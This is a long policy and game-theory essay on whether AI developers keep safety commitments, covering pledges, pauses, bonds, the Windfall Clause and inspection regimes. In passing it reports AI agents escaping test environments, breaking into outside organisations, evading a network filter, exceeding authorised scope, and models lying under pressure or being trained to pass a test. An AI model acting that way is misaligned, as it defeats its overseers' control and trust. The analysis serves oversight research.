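A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept its word, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. It might, for example, protect its weights well without disclosing how. Companies may also have earned points for things they would have done without the commitments. All of them described what their models could do, which they had to do anyway to sell them. Wang and colleagues did not compare the companies' conduct before and after signing, and they recommend that future commitments require reports that would let outsiders tell whether it changed.

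Vague promises are easy to score as kept. The companies committed to "advancing AI safety research" and "protecting children" without specifying how much or by what means. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

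Four of the 30 indicators concern ways to identify AI-made audio and images, and companies whose models generate neither received those four points automatically. Such a company with 11 points scores 37 percent. Without those four indicators, it would have 7 points out of 26, or 27 percent.

### Publishing a framework and obeying it

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The promise was easy to keep, the deadline was near, and anyone could check whether a framework had been published. Seven of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had signed. Of these, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published a framework. Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

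xAI had only a draft in February 2025. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as consisting largely of placeholders. She writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies. A more complete version appeared six months late.

The signatories also made a much more demanding promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had defined in advance. The promise has no deadline. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can raise one and still claim to have kept its word. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that three early policies set conditions for halting development but also allowed for later changes.

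xAI's framework of August 2025 included a precise limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. It may have become more honest, or xAI may have trained it to pass this particular test.

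The framework's own terms let xAI make exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework allows that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies, and it does not specify who decides this. One of the institute's reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Gallagher describes two less clear-cut disputes from February 2026. In one, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards at that level in case the model pursued goals of its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet the standard, but called the wording ambiguous. It said the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler,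 concluded that the wording was clear.

Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". It then released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first pointed to evaluations of the older model and later mentioned additional ones. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model, in which case Google could have kept its promise by delaying the Deep Think release by a week.

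### The review of July 2026

*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, 2026) reports on the Future of Life Institute's index. The index's best-known finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own near a danger threshold.

The index grades nine companies in six areas, but it does not measure how promises change. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators across those areas up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents and partly from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew well, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

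The finding about pauses comes from the experts' written comments. One expert judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another objected that OpenAI could relax its requirements in response to competitors. But according to the institute's own summary of that clause, OpenAI may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of others. "Weakened" therefore covers both small and large changes, from new exceptions to the removal of a pledge.

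The grades are even less useful for judging whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, although the company withdrew its pause commitment in between. Its safety framework still received the highest grade of any company's, a B−, because the experts assessed the quality of current policies. DeepSeek, which had published no framework and so had no pause commitment to withdraw, got an F.

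Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of the policies.

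### What made developers stop in 2026

Developers interrupted important work in 2026. Whether this is evidence that delayed commitments bind depends on what caused each interruption. After a public accident, a developer that carries on may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers within weeks. Even a developer that discounts the future at 30 percent a year then has reason to stop, whether or not it promised to.

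OpenAI's first pause followed such an accident. In July the company revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The pause lasted two weeks, according to an 18 August headline on Fortune's *OpenAI* news page. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

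Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had given up its general pause commitment in February, so the commitment can't have caused this pause.

In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the broader pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Either way, OpenAI was reacting to something that had just happened.

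The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted on its own test results, as intended under its Preparedness Framework. But it had just had several incidents of this kind, and would probably have hesitated to release the model even without a framework.

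OpenAI's handling of the earlier GPT-6 Astra may be the best example of a promise that constrained the company that made it. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach "Critical", the highest level of danger in its framework, for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the April 2025 framework requires extra safeguards during development once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach this level. OpenAI thus did what it had promised sixteen months earlier, even though this meant pausing some of its own work.

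However, the Hugging Face break-in had happened less than four weeks earlier. In February, without a similar recent incident, OpenAI had interpreted another requirement of the same framework in the way that was least burdensome for it. The contrast suggests that the incident mattered, though the two cases also differ in how dangerous the models were. A model that reached the Critical level in a year without such an incident would be a stronger test.

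All these pauses lasted weeks or at most a few months, while Karnofsky thought that Anthropic's old pledge might have required a pause of years. They do show that a developer can stop for a short time while its rivals continue, as OpenAI did for two weeks. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. That may be true of a long slowdown, though not of one as short as OpenAI's.

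### Cheap and near against costly and distant

| Commitment | Due date | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders check? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Low | Yes | Five of seven signatories in the index did, one of them late |
| White House commitments | From 2023 | Mostly low | Only what companies publish | Public evidence for 53% on average |
| xAI's limit on lying | Next release | Delay of one model | Yes, if xAI publishes the score | xAI released a model above the limit within a week |
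| OpenAI's safeguards at the Critical level | When a model approaches it | Weeks of delay | Partly | OpenAI acted, soon after a serious incident |
| OpenAI's share of compute | July 2027 | High at first, then falling | No | Sources report a large shortfall, and OpenAI disputes the terms |
| Pause at a danger threshold | Unknown | Possibly years of delay | Hardly | Four developers weakened or dropped it |

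Developers mostly kept the promise that was easy to fulfill, due soon, and possible for anyone to check. They backed away from a more demanding promise that had no date. Impatience could explain this, but so could competition, because keeping the demanding promises would also let rivals get ahead.

The table can't show whether cost, delay or secrecy matters most, because the three usually occur together. The most useful exception is xAI's limit, which applied immediately. xAI published the score showing the breach, yet still released the model. This suggests that visibility doesn't deter a developer from breaking a commitment if it faces no consequences. But this is a single case, and the experts ranked the company near the bottom for safety overall.

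The six cases in the table are also not fully independent, because OpenAI appears in most of them and the same few managers probably made several of the decisions. The true record could be better than it looks in the table, since journalists and watchdogs look for broken promises, and a developer that quietly delays a model to honour an old commitment may never make the news. It could also be worse, because nobody outside a company can detect a breach it doesn't disclose.

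OpenAI's compute pledge is the only expensive promise with a fixed deadline that has not yet passed. The pledge will probably be cheap to keep by then, so meeting it would be weak evidence of patience, and OpenAI could hardly blame competition for missing it.

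## Bargains between parties with unequal patience

AI developers have so far backed most of their promises with little more than their reputations. Outside parties can give a developer more to lose by breaking a promise if they threaten to end a useful relationship or hold the developer's money. Rivals can also make their own restraint depend on the developer's.

### Cooperation and the detection lag

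Suppose two developers promise each other to pace their work. While both keep the promise, each earns R a year. A developer that secretly races earns T a year until its rival finds out, which takes L years (the detection lag). From then on both race, and each earns P a year. With a discount factor of δ per year, the two choices are worth

keeping the promise: R / (1 − δ)

breaking it: [T × (1 − δ^L) + P × δ^L] / (1 − δ)

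Keeping the promise is at least as good if

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

On the right, T − R is what a developer gains each year by cheating before it is discovered, and T − P is how much its annual income falls after discovery. If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the threshold is 0.5. A developer with a discount factor of 0.8 (a discount rate of 25 percent) keeps the promise if the lag is one year, because 0.8 is above 0.5. If the lag is four years, δ^L is 0.41, so the developer cheats.

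| Discount rate per year | Longest lag at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years |
| 25% | 3.1 years |
| 70% | 1.3 years |

The table is for a relationship that could last forever. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that one developer wins the race for good, the future counts for less, and the longest lag for the developer at 25 percent falls from 3.1 to 1.6 years. If both know exactly when the race will end, the threat stops working. Neither has anything to lose in the last year, so both cheat then. That removes the reason to behave the year before, and so on back to the start. Developers who think transformative AI is close therefore have trouble trusting each other even if they are patient.

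When two developers differ in patience, the less patient one is the first to cheat, but the other can sometimes pay it to keep its promise. Suppose a breach takes four years to discover and the less patient developer discounts future payoffs at 25 percent a year. It keeps its promise if its rival pays it about 0.9 a year and stops paying on discovering a breach. The rival keeps 2.1 a year, still twice what it would earn in a race.

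### Payment now for safety later

Unequal patience also creates a reason to trade. Suppose that in five years a safety measure will cost a developer 100 and bring an outside party, such as a government or a foundation, a benefit of 100. A developer that discounts at 30 percent a year values the cost at 27 today, while an outside party that discounts at 3 percent values the benefit at 86. Any payment between 27 and 86 today leaves both better off by their own reckoning. If both discounted at the same rate, no payment would do so.

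In *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) proved that two players with different discount factors can usually reach outcomes that equally patient players can't, because each can take its rewards when it values them most. Fujishige and Chen (2013) added that a longer time horizon further expands the range of possible outcomes.

Keeping the bargain is harder. Players who are equally patient, and patient enough, can sustain any outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone. But Lehrer and Pauzner found that when players differ in patience, many trades fail however patient the players are.

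The developer's bargain has this problem because by year five the developer has already been paid, and it gains nothing more by paying the 100 it owes. Repeating the deal every year doesn't help, because from year five on the developer would pay 100 a year for old promises and receive at most 86 a year for new ones. At any discount rate, it does better by walking away when the first payment comes due.

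How the developer uses the payment depends on why its discount rate is high. If the company can earn 30 percent a year on its money, a payment of 27 grows to 100 by the due date, and it can afford to keep its commitment. If the rate is high because its managers expect to leave, they may spend the money and leave their successors to pay for the commitment.

### Money held in escrow

The outside party could ask the developer to put 100 in escrow, an account that a third party controls, and to forfeit the money if it breaks its promise. The deposit earns 3 percent interest, so a developer that keeps its promise gets 116 back after five years. At a discount rate of 30 percent, that is worth 31 today, so the deposit costs the developer 69 even without a breach.

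| Developer's discount rate | Cost today of the deposit | Cost today of the safety measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| 10% | 28 | 62 | 90 |
| 30% | 69 | 27 | 96 |
| 50% | 85 | 13 | 98 |

Bonding therefore costs the most for the least patient developers, whose promises most need it. The developer with a 30 percent discount rate would now ask for at least 96, more than the 86 the promise is worth to the outside party. A smaller deposit of 86 would grow to exactly 100 and still deter a breach, but the total cost would be 86 at every discount rate. That equals the promise's value to the outside party, so neither side could gain from the trade. The trade was attractive because the developer could keep its money for five years, which a full bond prevents.

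A bond can still be worthwhile when the safety measure's benefits far exceed its cost, as its supporters usually claim. If the public benefit in year five is 300, it is worth 259 today, and a government could pay the developer 96 and still have a large net gain.

The developer could also provide cheaper security. If it would lose 60 from damaged trust after a breach, the deposit only has to grow to 40. Alternatively, an insurer could guarantee the 100 for a fee. At 2 a year, paid in advance, the fee would have a present value of about 6 for the developer, which discounts at 30 percent. The insurer would need a legal claim on the developer's assets and would charge more for a company that it expected to default, so outsiders could also use the fee to estimate how likely a breach was.

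Competition makes the bond more expensive. A developer that would lose a lead worth 1,000 by stopping would rather forfeit a deposit of 100 than stop. The deposit would have to be about ten times as large, which would cost the developer around 690 today if its discount rate is 30 percent. If rivals agreed to stop too, the developer would lose less by stopping, so a smaller bond would be enough.

Staged payment avoids the need for a deposit. A government could divide a five-year research programme into yearly parts that cost 20 each and pay for each part when the developer delivers it. The developer would never have to repay money it has already spent, but the two sides would lose the gain from paying early. Staged payment suits research, which a developer can deliver in parts, better than a pause, whose cost comes all at once on a date that nobody knows in advance.

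### When the patient party pays last

Trammell's advice that patient donors let impatient ones spend first points to a division of labour that needs no bond.

Suppose two funders each have 100 to divide between safety research now and safety research in ten years. The patient funder cares equally about both periods, while the impatient funder gives the later period half as much weight as the earlier one. For simplicity, assume that the money earns no interest and that the value of research in each period grows with the logarithm of spending, so each further unit spent in a period does less good than the one before.

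| Who funds the research | Spending now | Spending in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The impatient funder alone | 67 | 33 |
| Both funders | 100, all from the impatient one | 100, all from the patient one |

The patient funder owes money later but has no temptation to keep it, because it will still want the research when payment is due. In the developer's bargain above, the promise was fragile because the less patient party performed last. Bargains should therefore hold better when the impatient party delivers first. However, an impatient developer demands a lot for waiting. At a discount rate of 30 percent a year, it would want 74 in five years for safety work that costs it 20 today.

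In the table, the impatient funder would have kept 33 for later if it were acting alone, but it spends everything now because it knows someone else will pay for the later period. Similarly, a developer might neglect long-term safety research because it expects foundations and governments to fund it. A patient foundation could threaten to pay only if the developer contributed, but the developer might not believe the threat, because the foundation wants the work done even more than the developer does.

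### The Windfall Clause

Some promises address competition instead of impatience. Under a Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers commit in advance to donate a large share of any extremely high profits. The clause was originally meant to spread the benefits of AI, but it would also make losing the race less frightening, because the winner would have to give away much of those profits.

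Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race. A firm's score is its capability minus the care that it takes, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care, between 0 and 1, is also the probability of avoiding a disaster in which everyone gets nothing. Let e measure how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, where 0 means as good as winning and 1 means as bad as a disaster. If all firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's care is

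care = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. A firm with a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5 takes care of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Now let the firms pledge a share τ of the prize, and let q measure, on the same scale as e, how bad they consider it for the money to go to the chosen causes. The clause replaces e with

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τq)

which is smaller whenever q is below 1. The next table applies the formulas to the same race with a q of 0.3. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping the whole prize.

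| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The leader doubles its payoff by promising to give away about two thirds of the prize, because the prize is worth nothing after a disaster. Bova and colleagues also find that the case for joining usually grows stronger as the race becomes more dangerous, for example because more firms enter. Gan's model, which also includes discounting, gives a similar result. If three developers gave half of the leadership prize to causes they didn't care about, they would agree to wait when a month was worth 5.75 percent, instead of 8.25 percent.

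The firms have to sign before they know who will win, and their incentives can change once they find out. Bova and colleagues accept that a firm that turns out to be ahead may want to weaken a strong clause, but they conclude that it would still prefer that clause to none. They therefore consider early pledges highly credible.

Their formulas support this only when the race is close. Their standard example has two firms whose capabilities range from 0 to 2, with an e of 0.5. Before the firms know their positions, each expects a payoff of 0.58 without a clause and 0.70 with a full pledge if q is 0.3, so both sign. Once the positions are known, a leader does better without the clause if it would choose a level of care above 0.7 anyway. This happens whenever its lead is above 0.35, which is about 68 percent of cases. A smaller pledge would reduce the temptation to abandon the clause, but a leader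 far enough ahead to be completely careful gains nothing from any pledge.

The winner might also become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, a danger O'Keefe and colleagues discuss. Signing, like pledging to pause, reveals little about a developer's patience, especially if the developer thinks extreme profits are unlikely.

To get firms to join, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only after every competitor has signed. This way, no firm risks being bound while others stay free, but a single refusal keeps the clause from taking effect. If each of five developers has an independent 80 percent chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is about 33 percent.

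### Pausing when others pause

A conditional commitment to pause applies the same idea to speed. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme with five steps. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models too. The developer then investigates the failure and adds safeguards. Work resumes only after the models meet a safety threshold.

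They describe four ways to run the scheme.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Nobody can enforce it |
| Contract between developers | Contractual penalties | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| One auditor for all | Agreements with the auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
| Law | A regulator with the power to fine | Legislators have to act first |

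Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor offers the best balance between what would benefit society and what developers might accept. The auditor could also pass warnings between companies, which may avoid some of the antitrust problems of direct agreements between competitors.

In the repeated game with a four-year detection lag, the developer with a discount rate of 25 percent cheats. A one-off contractual fine of 4.4 on discovery, about one and a half times its yearly income from cooperation, would stop it. At a discount rate of 50 percent, the fine would have to be 18.4, because an impatient developer gives little weight to a penalty that comes late. Detecting the breach within a year would remove the need for a fine at either discount rate.

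Developers in a coordinated pause largely stop fearing that they will lose ground, but they can still disagree about how long to wait. Suppose two developers each have a stake of 100 in the future, and another month of joint pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 1.5 percentage points. Each gains about 1.5 from the added safety. A developer that discounts at 3 percent a year loses 0.25 from the delay and wants to continue, while one that discounts at 30 percent loses 2.5 and wants to stop. The patient developer could pay the other slightly more than 1 for the month and still gain. The payment and the restraint would fall in the same month, so neither developer would have much time to regret the deal. Competition authorities would probably object if one rival paid another to slow down, but a government could make the payment itself.

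Alaga and Schuett note that developers that are behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. A leader that knows this has reason to reject a scheme in which a failed test at any one developer stops them all.

### Promises that only bind those who make them

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, asked whether such agreements could work better than punishing all risky development. They used a race model like the one Cimpeanu and colleagues later extended, in which careless teams move faster but may lose everything. Before each race, two teams can agree to be safe, and the agreement stands only if both accept it. Punishment slows down only teams that accept and then cheat, so a team that openly refuses can still take risks freely.

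The simulations repeatedly let successful behaviour spread through a population of 100 teams. When the risk from carelessness was low, teams that refused to commit and moved fast took over. At intermediate risk, the most successful teams made agreements, kept them and punished teams that broke them, but took risks against teams that refused to make one. A team that refused therefore lost the benefit of a careful opponent. At high risk, teams were careful without any agreement. Punishing every careless team also reduced carelessness, but it did so even where speed was better for the teams as a group.

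The results depend on effective punishment. In the favourable case, a punisher slowed itself by 0.3 to slow a cheat by 1. When punishment slowed both by 1, some teams signed agreements and cheated. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. The model also gives teams only one round in a hundred to cheat before punishment begins, but real developers may hide progress for much longer.

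The word "over-regulation" in the title depends on a narrow view of harm, because in this model a disaster destroys only the careless team's benefits. If carelessness makes teams 1.5 times as fast, they do better as a group by being careless whenever the risk is below 33 percent. Few people outside the company would call a one in three chance of an AI catastrophe low. Where the public bears the damage, letting developers opt out would leave some of the most dangerous conduct unrestrained.

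### The letter of July 2026

Developers have come closer to a conditional slowdown in public statements than in contracts. Axios reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that the company's slowdown pledge that month applied only if every rival slowed down too. Its author, a critic of the company, called this a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep.

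On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

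The signatories asked for the option to slow down if it became necessary. They did not name a danger level that would trigger a slowdown or promise that their employers would join one, so the letter contains no commitment that anyone could break. It is useful as evidence of why AI developers are moving fast. People who wanted speed for its own sake would have little reason to ask for a way to slow everyone at once, though the request required almost nothing of the signatories and some may have signed for appearances.

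### One unconditional step

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it would do only with others.

| Step | Who has to act | Response by the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access like that of employees | Anthropic, unconditionally | OpenAI pledged the same |
| Set common standards and limits on speed | Developers in democracies, with government help | General support from rivals, but no limits |
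| Coordinate with authoritarian states | Governments | The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents |

Only the first step was a unilateral commitment, and it did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace development and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk answered "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorses the full plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

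The order of the steps makes sense in the repeated game. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a breach within weeks instead of years, and quick detection lets even impatient developers rely on each other's promises. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, similarly expects voluntary standards to work better once evaluators can verify them. The first step also requires little sacrifice compared with a slowdown, so a developer can take it without waiting for its rivals.

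On 30 November, Anthropic went further on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on stronger models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Neither measure depended on what rivals did, which counts against Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. In Gan's example of three equal developers, a six-week delay would lower a developer's chance of winning the leadership prize by about 2 percentage points, so competition doesn't rule out a sacrifice of this size.

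How much Anthropic sacrificed is uncertain. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original training date or can check the new one. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and it kept releasing products. Tech Trenches accepts that there was probably some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to security and safety, and said it would extend the delay if their progress by January was too slow.

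OpenAI did not announce a matching delay that day. It called for common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out to faster ones, and said its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. If evaluators can't see training plans and results as employees do, a rival has little reason to believe they would catch a breach in time.

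## Verification, law and ownership as ways to bind later decisions

An outside party that wants to rely on a promise needs to know whom it binds and for how long, who can cancel it, and what happens if it is broken. The answers differ widely among inspectors inside a company, statutes, a signed accord and a company's share structure.

### Embedded evaluators and audits

An auditor visits a developer at intervals, compares its records with a standard (often the developer's own safety policy), and reports whether they match. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months with access similar to an employee's, and can learn of a training run while staff are still planning it.

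Suppose a developer secretly breaks a limit on training. If breaches are equally likely on any day of the year, a perfect yearly audit finds them after six months on average and always within twelve. An embedded evaluator with a 50 percent chance of noticing a breach in any month finds it after about two months on average. But if the developer keeps some projects out of the evaluator's sight and the monthly chance drops to 5 percent, a breach has a 54 percent chance of going unnoticed for a year. An evaluator with poor access can be less effective than a thorough yearly audit.

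Auditors and evaluators have to account for all of a developer's chips. If they see only the data centres the company shows them, they can't rule out a project somewhere else.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's duty to admit embedded evaluators rests on public pledges. Each company can end the arrangement when it likes, though this would somewhat damage its reputation. It can also weaken the arrangement, for example through confidentiality terms that stop evaluators from publishing their findings. Even a well-informed evaluator can only report a breach, and someone else has to respond before the developer has gained too much from it.

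### A pause between two countries

Governments that agree to pause AI development have the same problem, and no court can enforce their agreement. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and training would happen only in audited data centres. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long such a pause can last before one side would rather cheat or stop paying for inspections.

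In his example, the leading country starts six months ahead. If it stops alone, the follower needs twelve months to draw level, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that it closes by copying each month. If a is constant,

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

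For example, if copying starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research and closes 13.2 percent of the gap each month, the follower catches up in about 12 months (ln(4.9)/0.132).

If two countries agree to stop capability research but keep adding chips, the leader's lead stays the same, but a follower that starts a secret programme later has more compute and catches up sooner. A follower that cheats from the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, while one that begins after two years needs 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less than half as much time to notice and respond.

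### The payoffs behind the dates

Gan assumes that each government values survival at 1 and strategic control of AI at 4. The two countries share control equally unless one advances alone. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. A country's payoff falls by 0.8 if it develops AI and by 0.2 if it pauses.

| What a country does | Calculation | Payoff |
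|---|---|---|
| Pauses while the other pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances while the other pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advances while the other advances | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspection, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Inspection can change this. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would detect a secret programme, in findings per month, and w the time they have before it succeeds. A cheat escapes detection with probability e^(−mw) and gets 3.2. Otherwise the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

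2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. With 12 months to respond, m has to be 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months. Inspectors would then catch a secret programme in time in only 32 percent of cases. That is enough to remove the temptation, because a country that cheats and is caught loses the benefit of the pause.

Governments will also accept inspection only if it takes no more from them than they gain by pausing. Inspection at rate m lowers each government's payoff by 27 × m, and a pause is worth 1.5 more to it than a race, so it accepts an m of at most 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause.

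| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection | Gain from pausing, before that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After month 18.9 inspectors could still deter a breach, but the inspections would cost each government more than the pause is worth to it.

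### Terms that lengthen or shorten the pause

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time. The pause is planned to last 36 months.

| Change | Shortest catch-up time at which the pause holds, in months | Last month in which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
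| A country needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 8.94 | 10.8 |

In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. He applies that cut to the 10 percent risk used in the payoffs, which lowers it to 6.8 percent and raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for inspection.

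If inspection costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then, a party that starts cheating would not catch up before the scheduled restart, so this kind of cheating can no longer succeed.

All these dates come well before the end of the five years in Plan A. The catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so in this model an agreement that also froze both countries' stocks of chips would stop it from shrinking. Inspectors would then have to verify chip purchases as well as training.

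A government might also want more than the minimum protection. To catch 90 percent of secret programmes within the first 12 months, inspectors would need an m of 0.19, at a cost to each country of 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth. In this example, the pause is worth enough to justify making cheating unattractive, but not nearly impossible.

The payoffs come at the end of the period, and Gan leaves discounting out of the main calculation. With discounting, being caught late would hurt a cheating government less, so an impatient government would need closer inspection. In the cases he tested, though, the growth of compute and the cost of inspection changed the date most.

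### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and notes that there is no evidence for how to value survival and control. The result changes sharply when he uses the risks from his main scenario, 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause. Restarting would then be so dangerous that a country that caught the other cheating would rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is less deadly and the threat becomes credible, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, with a 25 percent risk at full speed, the pause adds so little safety that governments stop paying for inspection almost at once.

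In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader resumes after 36 months and still reaches the final capability level first, in month 39.6. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme.

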